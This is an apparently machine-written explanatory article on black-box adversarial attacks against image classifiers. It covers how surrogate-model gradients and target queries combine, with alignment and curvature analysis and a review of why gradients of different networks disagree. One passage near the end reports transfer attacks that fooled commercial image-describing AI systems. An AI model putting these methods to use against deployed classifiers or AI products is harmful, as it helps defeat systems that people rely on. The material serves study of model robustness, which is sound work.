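# Surrogate gradients in black-box adversarial attacks that combine transfer and queries: how they guide the search and when they mislead it

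## What is a surrogate gradient, and why combine it with queries?

An image classifier takes a picture's pixel values, returns a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to make the classifier get it wrong. An attacker with access to the classifier's internals usually finds such pictures by computing how the scores change as each pixel changes, then adjusting the pixels accordingly. The list of those rates of change is called a gradient.

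However, many deployed classifiers can only be accessed through a web interface, so outsiders can submit images and read the outputs but cannot compute a gradient. Instead, the attacker computes a surrogate gradient on a second classifier, whose parameters they have, and assumes that the target model will react similarly to the same change. This assumption often holds but sometimes fails badly. Hybrid attacks reduce this risk by taking a direction from the surrogate model, then querying the target model to check whether the step helped.

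### Losses and budgets

Here x is the original input, y is its correct class, and D is the number of input values. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) defines an untargeted attack as a search for an input x′ that the classifier assigns to any class other than y, while the distance between x′ and x stays within a perturbation budget ε. A targeted attack is harder because it has to reach one wrong class chosen in advance.

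The meaning of the budget depends on how distance is measured. Under the ℓ∞ norm, distance is the largest change to any single input value. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) sets ε at 16/255, so each pixel value may change by up to 16 of its 255 brightness steps. Under the ℓ2 norm, distance is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attack can alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy* (Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto, 2022) uses an ℓ2 budget of √(0.001·D). For a large colour image with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, this is about 16.4, or about 8 brightness steps per value if spread evenly.

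The attacker also needs a number to push upward, the attack loss L. One common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class:

$$L(x) = -\log p_y(x).$$

The other is the margin loss, the best score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct one:

$$L(x) = \max_{c \neq y} z_c(x) - z_y(x),$$

where z_c is the model's score for class c. The margin is negative while the classifier is right and turns positive when the prediction flips, which makes it a convenient gauge of progress. In a targeted attack the chosen class takes the place of the best wrong one. When the target returns probabilities, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, take their logarithms before computing the margin, because a well-trained network tends to put nearly all its probability on one class and the raw differences then carry little information.

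### Climbing the loss

With the true gradient g in hand, the standard procedure is projected gradient ascent. Each iteration takes a step of size η and then pulls the result back inside the budget if it has strayed out:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\left(x_t + \eta\, d_t\right), \qquad d_t = \frac{g_t}{\lVert g_t\rVert_2}\ \ (\ell_2) \quad\text{or}\quad d_t = \operatorname{sign}(g_t)\ \ (\ell_\infty).$$

Here Π is the projection, which replaces a point outside the allowed region with the nearest point inside it. Both versions of the step come from the approximation that a small change δ changes the loss by about g·δ. If the total length of δ is limited, the best δ points along g. If only the change to each pixel is limited, the best δ moves every pixel by the full amount in whichever direction raises the loss. Most papers call the method projected gradient descent, or PGD, even though the loss goes up.

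A surrogate gradient slots into this formula in place of g. Let v be the surrogate gradient scaled to unit length. By the same approximation, a step of η along v changes the target's loss by

$$\eta\,\lVert g\rVert_2\,\alpha, \qquad \alpha = \frac{v^{\top} g}{\lVert g\rVert_2},$$

and α, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, is what later sections call alignment. A positive α means that a small enough step helps. When α is negative the step does harm, and near zero it does almost nothing. (A direction can also be right at the start and wrong a little further on.) The attacker does not know α, since it depends on the hidden g.

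### From substitute models to transfer attacks

Attacks that use a stand-in model predate the current interest in deep networks. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) considered an attacker who knows what type of classifier a system uses but has neither its parameters nor its training data. The attacker collects similar data, labels it with the target's own answers where possible, trains a "surrogate classifier" on it and follows that classifier's gradient. One of their test cases was the detection of malicious PDF files. They noted that the gradient can lead into regions with hardly any training data, where the surrogate's values are a poor guide to the target's. To counter this, they added a term to the objective that pulled the search towards known legitimate samples.

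Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, removed the need for a large collection of data. Their attacker starts with a small set of inputs, asks the target for labels and trains a "substitute" network on the answers. The attacker then uses the substitute's gradients to find the directions in which its output changes fastest around each training point, places new points a short way along those directions, has the target label them, and retrains. The training set doubles each round, so six rounds turned 100 digits that the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad into 6,400 labelled inputs.

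They tried this on a digit classifier that the company MetaMind had trained and hosted for them, without access to its internals. The hosted model misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples made with the substitute that began from 150 standard test images, and 78.72% of those made with the substitute that began from trackpad drawings. The second substitute classified only 67% of ordinary digits correctly, so a surrogate can be useful even if it is a poor classifier. In a separate test, the researchers trained a target on their own machine so that they could compute its gradients too. The signs of its gradients agreed with those of its substitutes at far more pixels than they would if the signs were independent, mostly near the centre of the image, where the digit is.

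A companion paper by Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), *Transferability in Machine Learning*, extended the method to other kinds of model. With a simple logistic-regression substitute and 800 queries, the attack reached misclassification rates of 96.19% against a classifier hosted by Amazon and 88.94% against one hosted by Google.

These rates deserve some caution because the MetaMind experiment used 28×28 grey-scale digits and let each pixel move by 30% of the range from black to white. Transfer is much harder with natural photographs and tighter limits on pixel changes. Wang and colleagues ran a basic iterative sign-gradient attack for ten steps on ResNet-50, a common image network, using 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs. The altered images fooled ResNet-50 itself 99.6% of the time, but they fooled Inception-v3, another convolutional network, only 17.7% of the time and a vision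 transformer, whose architecture is quite different, 7.5%. A single large step did worse on ResNet-50 (49.2%) but better on Inception-v3 (32.8%). A natural explanation is that the extra steps fitted the images to peculiarities of the surrogate. Refined methods transfer far better. One that Wang and colleagues tested fooled Inception-v3 81.9% of the time and the transformer 46.3%.

All of these are transfer attacks: the attacker finishes the adversarial example on the surrogate and only then tries it on the target. In the threat model of *Defense That Attacks* (2025), the attacker sends the target no queries while making the example. Papernot's attacker does query the target, but only to train the surrogate, not to check whether the adversarial example is improving. A transfer attack therefore cannot recover from a bad direction. The surrogate's loss can rise at every step while the target's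 loss stays flat or falls, and the attacker has no way to detect this while making the example. Cheng and colleagues attribute the disappointing success rates of transfer attacks to this lack of adjustment.

Some attacks still train a substitute. For example, the method in *Contract And Conquer* (2026) alternates between training a surrogate on the target's outputs and attacking that surrogate.

### Estimating the gradient by queries

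The other way to replace the missing gradient is to measure it. Suppose the target returns class scores, so that the attacker can compute L for any input. Pick a unit-length direction u, move a tiny distance σ along it, and compare:

$$\frac{L(x+\sigma u) - L(x)}{\sigma} \approx u^{\top} g.$$

This finite difference gives the slope of the target's loss along u. It takes two queries, or one if L(x) is already known. Measuring the slope along every pixel in turn would recover the whole gradient.

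Chen and colleagues calculated how many queries that would take. The Inception-v3 network takes images of 299 × 299 pixels with three colour channels, so D is 268,203. Measuring once on either side of each value takes 536,406 queries per gradient, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. Their attack avoids computing the full gradient by updating small batches of pixels at a time. They accepted the extra queries because measuring the target directly avoids any loss in transfer.

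The random gradient-free estimate (RGF) economises differently. It draws q random directions, measures the slope along each, and averages:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{L(x+\sigma u_i) - L(x)}{\sigma}\, u_i.$$

Each direction is weighted by how steeply the loss rises along it, so a direction along which the loss falls gets a negative weight, which reverses it. If there are enough directions and they are spread evenly over the input space, their weighted average points along the gradient of the loss, g.

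The number of directions needed depends on D. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one, so each measurement gives little information about g. Cheng and colleagues derived a formula for the estimate's error that quantifies this. For q uniformly random directions, the best-scaled estimate accounts for a fraction q/(D + q − 1) of the squared length of the true gradient. With 50 directions, the fraction is about 1.6% for the small colour images of the CIFAR datasets (32 × 32 × 3, so D = 3,072) and about 0.02% for Inception-v3 inputs. Reaching one half takes D − 1 directions, barely fewer than estimating the gradient pixel by pixel would take.

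Ascent can still succeed with such crude estimates because the small gains from many steps add up, but it takes a lot of queries. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) used a method closely related to RGF that samples directions in opposite pairs. Their targeted attacks on Inception-v3 succeeded 99.2% of the time, with a median of 11,550 queries per image.

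### One round of a hybrid attack

A surrogate gradient requires no queries, only some computation on the attacker's own hardware, and it can be useful even when it aligns poorly with the true gradient. If the alignment were only 0.05, the formula above implies that an RGF estimate at Inception-v3 size would need roughly 670 random directions to do as well. Queries are useful in turn because a single one can reveal that a surrogate direction is wrong. Lord and colleagues describe the two approaches as complementary for this reason.

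In its simplest form, one iteration goes as follows. The attacker holds a current picture x_t and already knows the target's loss there.

1. Compute the gradient of the attack loss on the surrogate model at x_t, and scale it to unit length to get v.
2. Form a trial picture by stepping along it and projecting back into the budget: x′ = Π(x_t + ηv).
3. Send x′ to the target model and compute L(x′) from the scores that come back.
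4. If L(x′) is higher than L(x_t), keep x′ as the new current picture. If not, stay at x_t and try something else.

The loop ends when the target misclassifies the picture or the queries run out.

Suppose the target gives a photograph of a dog 0.70 for "dog" and 0.20 for "wolf", its second choice, so the margin loss is −0.50. After a step along the surrogate gradient, the scores are 0.64 and 0.25. The loss has risen to −0.39, so the attacker keeps the step. The next trial gives −0.42. The surrogate may well have predicted another gain, but only the target's loss counts, so the attacker discards the step and goes back to the previous image, having used one query.

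Published methods differ mainly in what the attacker does instead in the fourth step. The attacker might reverse the direction, shorten the step, switch to another surrogate or fall back on random measurements. Some methods use the surrogate gradient only to bias the random directions in an RGF estimate, rather than stepping along it.

Lord and colleagues' attack stays close to the simple loop, trying surrogate gradients first and other surrogate-derived directions only when the gradients fail. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate and VGG-16, an older network, as the target, it succeeded on 99.9% of images at a median of 6 queries. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 11,550 queries of Ilyas and colleagues, whose attacks were targeted and used a different norm and budget. Still, such a large difference is hard to explain by the set-up alone.

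### What the attacker is assumed to have

The loop assumes that the attacker has a surrogate that resembles the target. According to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), the surrogate's training data must closely resemble the target's, and building a surrogate for a complicated target takes a lot of computation. Papernot's trackpad digits show that a looser resemblance between the training data can be enough for an easy task. Research on photographs mostly avoids the problem. Lord and colleagues, for example, took both surrogates and targets from a public library of pretrained ImageNet networks, which is convenient but gives the attacker an advantage. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026), which studies a different kind of attack, lists the dependence on surrogates that transfer well, or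 on extra training, as a limitation of many methods in this family.

The attacker also needs usable outputs from the target. In the score-based setting, the target returns class scores or probabilities, so the attacker can compute L directly. Real services often return less. When Ilyas and colleagues attacked Google's Cloud Vision service, it returned scores for only a few top classes, and the scores did not sum to one. In the label-only setting, the target returns only its top class, so most small steps don't change the output and the attacker needs a different method.

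Queries are limited because they cost money and heavy querying makes an attacker easier to notice. Ilyas and colleagues cite an image-recognition service that charged upwards of $2.40 per thousand predictions beyond the first 2,500, which puts a million-query attack at about $2,400. Researchers usually cap the number of queries in their experiments (Lord and colleagues allow 10,000 per image) and report both the success rate and the median number of queries.

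People disagree about whether real attackers have both class scores and a good surrogate, and Lord and colleagues decline to take a side. They are interested in how similarly different networks behave. Other researchers use attacks to measure how robust a model is. They usually use PGD with the true gradient, which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes as the standard benchmark for evaluating defences. But PGD can make a defence look stronger than it is if the defence merely flattens the model's gradient near the training data, an effect known as gradient masking. The attack then finds no slope to climb, even though adversarial examples still exist a little further away.

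Papernot and colleagues observed this in a digit classifier. They trained it on adversarial examples with small perturbations (ε = 0.15) and attacked it with larger ones (ε = 0.4). Single-step attacks using the model's own gradient succeeded 43.29% of the time, while attacks from a substitute succeeded 71.25% of the time, so the direct test overstated the model's robustness. When they trained with ε = 0.3 instead, the order reversed, with 29.56% for the direct attack and 10.30% for the substitute. Judging the defence by that 10.30% alone would have overrated it, because a transfer attack can fail when the target is robust or when the surrogate is poor. Queries during the attack help to distinguish these cases by showing whether the target's loss rises along the surrogate's direction.

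## What does it mean for the surrogate gradient to point the wrong way?

An attacker who steps along a surrogate gradient and sees the target's loss fall doesn't know why the step failed. The surrogate gradient may point against the true gradient, in which case the opposite step might have worked. It may be almost perpendicular to the true gradient, so that neither direction helps much. Or it may point the right way, but the step was too large. All three cases count as misdirection because the step failed to raise the target's loss, but the attacker should respond to each differently.

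### Slope and curvature

The approximation ηα‖g‖ can't explain an overlong step, because it treats the loss as a straight ramp. On a straight ramp, a step in a good direction helps however long it is, and unless α is exactly zero, either v or −v always works. Real loss surfaces bend. The next term of the Taylor series accounts for this:

$$L(x \pm \eta v) \approx L(x) \pm \eta\,\alpha\,\lVert g\rVert_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^2 \kappa.$$

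Here κ = vᵀHv is the curvature along v, the rate at which the slope changes as the input moves in that direction, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the target's loss. Reversing the step changes the sign of the slope term but not of the curvature term, so if the surface bends downwards along v, the curvature term is negative in both directions. The curvature term also grows with the square of the step size, so doubling the step doubles the slope term and quadruples the curvature term.

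*Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Ma et al., 2020) introduces SWITCH, an attack based on the first-order version of this formula. When a step along v fails, SWITCH tries −v. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the first-order version becomes inaccurate for larger steps, so v and −v can both fail. They use a step size of η = 0.1 under the ℓ2 norm. Suppose an attacker uses the same step size and the true gradient has length 2. (The gradient length and the curvatures below are made up for illustration.) With α = 0.1, the slope term is 0.02 and the curvature term is 0.005κ.

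| α | κ | Change after a step along v | Change after a step along −v | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −3 | +0.005 | −0.035 | Keep the step |
| 0.1 | −6 | −0.010 | −0.050 | Shorten the step |
| −0.1 | −3 | −0.035 | +0.005 | Reverse it |
| −0.1 | +6 | +0.010 | +0.050 | Reverse it, although it gained |
| 0.01 | −6 | −0.028 | −0.032 | Try another direction |

With κ = −3 and α = 0.1, the curvature term cancels three quarters of the slope term, so the step still gains a little. With κ = −6, the curvature term outweighs the slope term, and a step along v loses 0.01. Reversing would be worse, since a step along −v loses 0.05. The attacker should instead take a shorter step along v. At η = 0.05, the slope term is 0.01 and the curvature term is −0.0075, which leaves a gain of 0.0025.

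Setting the change to zero in the formula gives the general condition. Both directions fail when κ is negative and

$$|\alpha| < \frac{\eta\,|\kappa|}{2\,\lVert g\rVert_2}.$$

In the example, the threshold is 0.075 for κ = −3 and 0.15 for κ = −6, so an alignment of 0.1 is enough in the first case but too small in the second. There is therefore no sharp line between a nearly useless direction and a step that is too long. Any direction with positive alignment gives some gain if the step is short enough, but that gain is at most (α‖g‖)²/(2|κ|). For κ = −6, this maximum is about 0.0033 when α = 0.1 and 0.00003 when α = 0.01, and the latter is hardly worth a query.

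### What the queries can tell apart

One trial query gives only the change after the forward step. A fall of 0.01 could come from a reversed gradient on a gentle slope, or from a well-aligned gradient and too long a step. Querying the reverse step as well helps distinguish the two. Half the difference between the forward and reverse changes is the slope term, and half their sum is the curvature term. In the second row of the table, half the difference is +0.02, so v points uphill and the attacker should shorten the step. In the third row it is −0.02, so v points downhill. This works only as far as the second-order approximation holds over the whole step.

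In the fourth row, the surrogate gradient points downhill, but the surface bends upwards strongly enough that the forward step still raises the loss by 0.01. The simple loop keeps any step that raises the loss, so it accepts this one and never tries the reverse step, which would have gained 0.05. This isn't misdirection by the definition used here, because the loss went up. The rate at which forward steps fail is therefore not the same as the rate at which alignment is negative, since a forward step can fail with positive alignment or succeed with negative alignment.

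A much smaller test step would reveal the sign. At a distance of 0.001 along v, the loss in the fourth row changes by about −0.0002, almost entirely because of the slope. Cheng and colleagues rely on such a finite difference when they assume "without loss of generality" that α is never negative, since the attacker can replace v with −v if it is. The assumption is mathematically harmless, but learning the sign uses a query without updating the image. A change of 0.0002 can also easily disappear if the target rounds its scores.

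### How long is too long?

The attacker knows neither κ nor ‖g‖, so the formulas above explain a failure better than they predict one. Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*, work with a limit on curvature instead of its exact value. Suppose that the gradient never changes by more than M per unit of distance travelled. Then a step of length η along v gains at least

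$$\eta\,\alpha\,\lVert g\rVert_2 - \tfrac{1}{2} M \eta^2.$$

The bound is for minimising a function, but it also holds for maximising one if the signs are changed. The guaranteed gain is largest at η = α‖g‖/M, where it equals α²‖g‖²/(2M), and every shorter step also guarantees some gain. In the example with M = 6 and α = 0.1, that step length is about 0.033, a third of the step the attacker took.

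This best-case gain is proportional to the square of the alignment α, because a poorly aligned direction gains less per unit of distance and the safe step along it is also shorter. Halving α halves the safe step and quarters the guaranteed gain. Cheng, Wu and Zhu therefore measure how good a direction is by its squared alignment, and in their convergence bound for smooth convex functions, the number of iterations needed is inversely proportional to it. An attack with a fixed step size doesn't adjust its step to the alignment, so its first-order gain is proportional to α.

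A neural network's loss is not convex, so the convergence bound doesn't carry over directly. The one-step guarantee needs only the limit M, but even that can fail, because many networks contain units whose output has a kink where the gradient jumps. For these networks it is safer to read κ as the average bend over the length of the step than as a property of the starting point. A step size is also hard to interpret without knowing how many dimensions it is spread over. Cheng and colleagues use η = 2 for Inception-v3, which is twenty times the step in SWITCH. Spread evenly, though, it changes each value by about one brightness level, compared with about half a level for SWITCH on CIFAR images.

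### Steps that don't follow v exactly

So far the step has gone straight along v, as under the ℓ2 norm. An ℓ∞ attack steps along the sign of v instead, which can turn a good direction into a bad one. Suppose an image has three pixels, the surrogate gradient v is (3, 1, 1) and the true gradient is (1, −1, −1). Their dot product is +1 and their alignment is about 0.17, so a short step along v raises the loss. The sign step increases all three pixels equally, and its dot product with the true gradient is −1, so it lowers the loss. The surrogate gradient has the correct sign only for the first pixel, where it is largest, and the sign step discards the differences in size.

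The first-order gain of a sign step is the sum of the true gradient's absolute values over the pixels where its sign matches the surrogate's, minus the sum over the pixels where the signs differ, all multiplied by the step size η. In high dimensions, cosine alignment between the two gradients is a reasonable but imperfect guide to this gain.

Projection causes a similar gap. Once the image reaches the edge of the perturbation budget, pulling it back removes part of the step. The remaining part may have a different alignment from v, and it is the only part the attacker's query tests.

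### What a small alignment is worth

A surrogate gradient with an alignment of 0.1 is about 84 degrees from the true gradient. This is usually still better than searching at random, because most random directions are much closer to perpendicular to the true gradient.

A single random direction has an expected squared alignment of 1/D. For CIFAR images, with D = 3,072, this corresponds to an alignment of about 0.018. For an RGF estimate from q directions, the formula of Cheng and colleagues puts the squared alignment at about q/(D + q − 1). Setting this equal to α² and solving for q gives the number of random directions that the surrogate gradient replaces:

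$$q = \frac{\alpha^2 (D-1)}{1-\alpha^2}.$$

For α = 0.108 the answer is about 36, and for α = 0.235 it is about 180. These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured. If each direction takes one query, they are also the number of queries. If the attacker makes the random directions perpendicular to one another, as Cheng, Wu and Zhu do, each direction gives slightly more information and the figures become 36 and 170.

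By the same calculation, alignment is "near zero" when its square is below 1/D. A surrogate gradient below that cut-off helps less than one random direction, and Cheng and colleagues' method then gives it less weight than uniform sampling would. The cut-off is an alignment of magnitude 0.018 for CIFAR images and 0.002 for images of Inception-v3's input size.

Nor does the attacker have to choose between the surrogate and random directions. According to a lemma of Cheng, Wu and Zhu, adding q perpendicular random directions to a surrogate direction and measuring the slope along each gives an expected squared alignment of

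$$\alpha^2 + \frac{q}{D-1}\,(1-\alpha^2).$$

With α = 0.108 and q = 50 on CIFAR images, the expected squared alignment is 0.028, compared with 0.016 for the 50 random directions alone. Adding the surrogate raises it by about 70% for one extra query. The surrogate's sign doesn't matter, because the measured slope corrects it.

The conversion into queries can overstate the surrogate's value because a surrogate's errors may repeat from step to step, whereas an estimate from random directions makes fresh errors that partly cancel. Suppose that the true gradient stays fixed for ten steps of length 0.1, with α = 0.235 each time. The image moves 0.235 in the useful direction. It ends up about 0.39 from where it started if the sideways errors are independent, but 1.0 away if they are identical, which uses more than twice as much of the perturbation budget for the same progress. Surrogate gradients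 probably fall between these extremes.

### Alignments that researchers have measured

Ma and colleagues measured how well the gradients of eight surrogates align with those of a WRN-28, a wide residual network that classifies CIFAR-10 images. Average alignment ranged from 0.108 to 0.235 for untargeted attacks and from 0.085 to 0.189 for targeted ones. By the formula above, each surrogate gradient in the targeted range is equivalent to between 22 and 114 queries. The best surrogate's gradient is about 76 degrees away from the target's on average, though even the weakest surrogate is several times better aligned than a random direction.

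Estimating the gradient with queries can give better alignment than a surrogate, but it can take thousands of queries. *Query-efficient Meta Attack to Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compares estimated with true gradients for a ResNet-34 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. In untargeted attacks, the ZOO attack, which estimates the gradient one coordinate at a time, reached an average alignment of 0.395 but needed 25,344 queries. The paper's own attack, which uses a trained model to help estimate the gradient, reached 0.356 with 3,268 queries. For targeted attacks, its alignment dropped to 0.225 with 12,897 queries. The best CIFAR-10 surrogate gave about the same alignment in the untargeted case without any queries, but the datasets and targets differ, so the comparison is only rough.

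Average alignment is a poor basis for choosing between two reasonably good surrogates, as a table from Ma and colleagues shows. With DenseNet-190 as the surrogate, average alignment was 0.184 and the attack needed 48 queries on average. With ResNeXt-101 (16×64d), the best-aligned of the eight surrogates, it needed 63. If the number of queries were inversely proportional to alignment, as one might expect for a fixed step size, ResNeXt-101 should have needed about 38. Ma and colleagues conclude from the table that higher alignment means fewer queries, as theory suggests, and one pair out of order doesn't refute that as a general tendency among the eight.

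This may be partly because the query counts are averaged over successful attacks only. If an attack on a difficult image fails with one surrogate but succeeds after many queries with another, only the second surrogate's average includes that image. The two averages may therefore cover different sets of images.

Averaging the alignments causes a separate problem. Suppose the number of queries each image needs is proportional to 1/α. One surrogate has an alignment of 0.184 on every image. Another has 0.40 on half of them and 0.07 on the rest, for a higher average of 0.235. The second needs about 55% more queries on average, because it saves fewer queries on the easy images than it adds on the hard ones. This example is invented, but it shows how the ordering of DenseNet-190 and ResNeXt-101 could arise even if the theory is correct.

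### Do the averages keep the sign?

An average can easily hide negative alignment. Ma and colleagues do not state whether they averaged the signed cosines or their absolute values, and the two lead to different conclusions. For example, a surrogate with an alignment of +0.30 on half the images and −0.17 on the other half points the wrong way on half the images. Its average absolute alignment is 0.235, while its signed average is 0.065.

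Their table includes random vectors, with average cosines of 0.026 and 0.022, which help test whether the published averages are signed or absolute. A uniformly random direction is as likely to point downhill as uphill, so its signed cosine should average zero, and over a thousand images the average would normally fall within about 0.001 of that. The reported values are therefore very unlikely to be signed averages for uniform random directions. They don't fit absolute values well either, because the average absolute cosine for such directions in 3,072 dimensions is about 0.014. Perhaps the random vectors weren't uniform, or the calculation involved some other step. Until that is settled, it is safest to treat the published alignments as indicating how much information the surrogate gradients carry, and as only weak evidence about how often those gradients point uphill.

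*RobustBlack* (2024) averages the cosine between surrogate and target gradients over 1,000 ImageNet images for each pair of models. It describes the scale as running from 0, for perpendicular gradients, to 1, for perfectly aligned ones, but an individual cosine can be as low as −1. The average can therefore be positive even if the surrogate points the wrong way on many images. To know how many, a reader would need the share of negative cosines, or at least the spread. The meta-attack comparison is more informative because it gives a standard deviation. The cosines for its targeted estimates average 0.225 with a standard deviation of 0.090, so if they are roughly bell-shaped, very few are negative.

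Alignment also changes during the attack. Cheng and colleagues tracked the average cosine between the gradients of a ResNet-152 surrogate and an Inception-v3 target at each iteration. The surrogate gradient was useful at first and became less so as the attack went on. Alignment measured on unaltered images therefore tends to overstate how much the surrogate will help later, when the image has changed.

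## Why do the gradients of two models disagree?

Two networks trained on the same photographs usually give the same labels, but their gradients around the same image can be very different. Training pushes a network's outputs towards the correct answers on the training images, but it doesn't directly constrain how those outputs change when a pixel changes.

Most of the evidence about causes is indirect, because researchers usually measure transfer rates rather than the angle between the gradients. Transfer also depends on how robust the target is and how large a change the attacker may make, so a low transfer rate does not prove that the gradients disagree.

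### Two early analyses

Early work on small images attributed transfer to perturbations that line up with the weights of both models. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found that this explanation did not hold for larger networks. They compared three ResNets, GoogLeNet and VGG-16 on 100 ImageNet photographs that all five classified correctly. The gradients of different networks were nearly perpendicular, but their decision boundaries, the surfaces where the predicted class changes, lined up well.

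A single step along one network's gradient still fooled each of the others on 75% to 93% of the images. The steps were very long, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 brightness levels per pixel value. When Liu and colleagues kept the change below 2 levels in a separate optimisation-based attack, the images still fooled the network used to make them but transferred poorly.

Long steps can make up for poor alignment. For a 224 × 224 colour image with values from 0 to 1, changing every value by 23 levels gives a step with a Euclidean length of about 35. Even if the alignment were only 0.02, the image would move 0.7 along the target's true gradient, which is seven times the entire step that SWITCH takes on CIFAR images. An alignment of 0.02 is about eight times what is typical for a random direction at that image size. "Perpendicular" was a fair description of the angles, but it understated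 the gradients' usefulness.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, looked for the properties that decide whether an attack transfers. They treated the target's loss as locally linear, which gives the same first-order formula as before. A step that uses the whole ℓ2 budget ε along the surrogate gradient changes the target's loss by

$$\varepsilon\,\alpha\,\lVert g\rVert_2 \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_2.$$

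Two of their three measures, the size of the target's input gradient ‖g‖ and the alignment α, appear in this formula. The gradient's size limits the damage that any small perturbation can do. The third measure is the variability of the surrogate's loss, meaning how much the loss at a given point would change if the same kind of model were trained on a different sample of data. A highly variable surrogate has peaks in its loss that are specific to its training sample, and an attack may climb one of these where the target has no peak.

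Experiments tested these measures on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, with models ranging from logistic regression to convolutional networks. Attacks succeeded more often when the surrogate's gradient was better aligned with the target's, and targets with larger input gradients were easier to attack. Simpler surrogates usually worked better than complex ones because their losses varied less. The attacker could not query the target, and the formulation is for two-class problems, so the results are weak evidence of how a hybrid attack would behave with a thousand classes. Later work on large image models has mostly kept the complex surrogate and tried to remove the unstable part of its gradient.

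### Rough loss surfaces

Variability offers a way to reconcile the two findings of Liu and colleagues. A gradient is a derivative, so fine detail affects it far more than it affects the loss itself. Suppose that a surrogate's loss along some line rises steadily with slope 1, and that a ripple of amplitude 0.01 and wavelength 0.02 sits on top:

$$L(s) = s + 0.01\,\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi s}{0.02}\right).$$

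The ripple never moves the loss by more than 0.01, but its own slope swings between −3.14 and +3.14. At about 40% of the points on the line, the total slope is negative and the gradient points the wrong way. Two models with the same trend and different ripples would have similar decision boundaries and poorly aligned gradients, which is the pattern that Liu and colleagues reported. (The numbers here are invented, and their study did not test this mechanism.)

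If ripples cause the disagreement, averaging the gradient over nearby points should reduce it, because the ripples partly cancel and the trend remains. The benchmark of Wang and colleagues includes a fairly clean comparison, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. MI-FGSM, a sign-gradient attack that keeps a decaying sum of earlier gradients, fooled Inception-v3 on 37.4% of images and a plain vision transformer on 14.5%. VMI-FGSM, a variant that corrects each gradient towards the average over its neighbourhood, fooled them on 57.3% and 31.9%. Both attacks fooled ResNet-50 itself more than 99% of the time, so the averaging improved transfer without making the attack any stronger on the surrogate.

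More smoothing isn't always better. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (Niu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) plots the surrogate's loss around finished adversarial examples. Momentum alone led to high, narrow peaks. Random sampling around the image led to flatter regions, and a method that also penalises the length of the gradient led to even flatter ones, but with a lower maximum loss. Niu and colleagues attribute this to the random samples, whose average gives an unstable direction. Their method instead draws each new sample along the gradient found at the previous one.

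### High-frequency noise

In an image, low frequencies are gradual changes in brightness across large areas, and high frequencies are rapid changes from one pixel to the next. A gradient has one value per pixel, so it can be split into frequencies in the same way. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, cite earlier analysis that places the surrogate-specific part of the gradient mainly in the high frequencies. They therefore apply a discrete cosine transform, multiply each component by

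$$\phi(d) = (1-d)^p,$$

and transform back. Here d runs from 0 for a uniform shift in brightness to 1 for the finest pattern, and p sets how strongly the filter suppresses fine detail.

It is easy to calculate what such a filter could gain. Suppose that a fraction h of the surrogate gradient's squared length lies in high frequencies, and that this part has no alignment at all with the true gradient. Removing it and rescaling the rest to unit length changes the alignment to

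$$\alpha' = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{1-h}}.$$

With h = 0.75, filtering raises an alignment of 0.1 to 0.2, which roughly quadruples the number of random directions that the surrogate gradient replaces. If the target's loss also responds to the high frequencies that the filter removes, filtering improves the alignment less and may reduce it.

The published results support gradient filtering only as part of a larger method. Yuan and colleagues attacked commercial systems that describe images in words, using three open image encoders as surrogates. Their attack improved the success rate over the strongest earlier attack they tested by 12.3% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 10.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. But they also changed the objective to compare high-frequency components of the encoders' internal features, so we can't tell from the overall gain how much the gradient filter contributed.

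In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that vision transformers trained on the same dataset rely on similar low and middle frequencies to classify images but respond differently to high ones. Their attack amplifies the shared frequencies and suppresses gradients specific to the surrogate. On average it beat GNS-HFA, the best of the earlier methods, by 7.2% on transformer targets and 2.3% on convolutional ones.

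GNS-HFA doesn't fit the simple version of this explanation well, though, because it deliberately amplifies high frequencies. With the transformer Visformer-S as the surrogate, it fooled the standard transformer ViT-B/16 49.1% of the time, compared with 18.5% for a basic momentum attack. GNS-HFA also rescales the gradients inside the network, which may account for the improvement. Comparing surrogate and target gradients one frequency band at a time would test the explanation more directly than success rates do.

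### Architecture

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so its early layers respond to local patterns. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and lets each patch use information from all the others. Such different computations probably have different sensitivities, and Wang and colleagues did find a gap in attack success rates. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, MI-FGSM fooled three other convolutional networks 37.4% to 57.9% of the time and four transformers 14.5% to 28.1% of the time. GRA, the strongest gradient-averaging method among the benchmark's gradient-based attacks, narrowed the gap but did not close it, raising those ranges to 81.9–84.6% and 46.3–72.9%.

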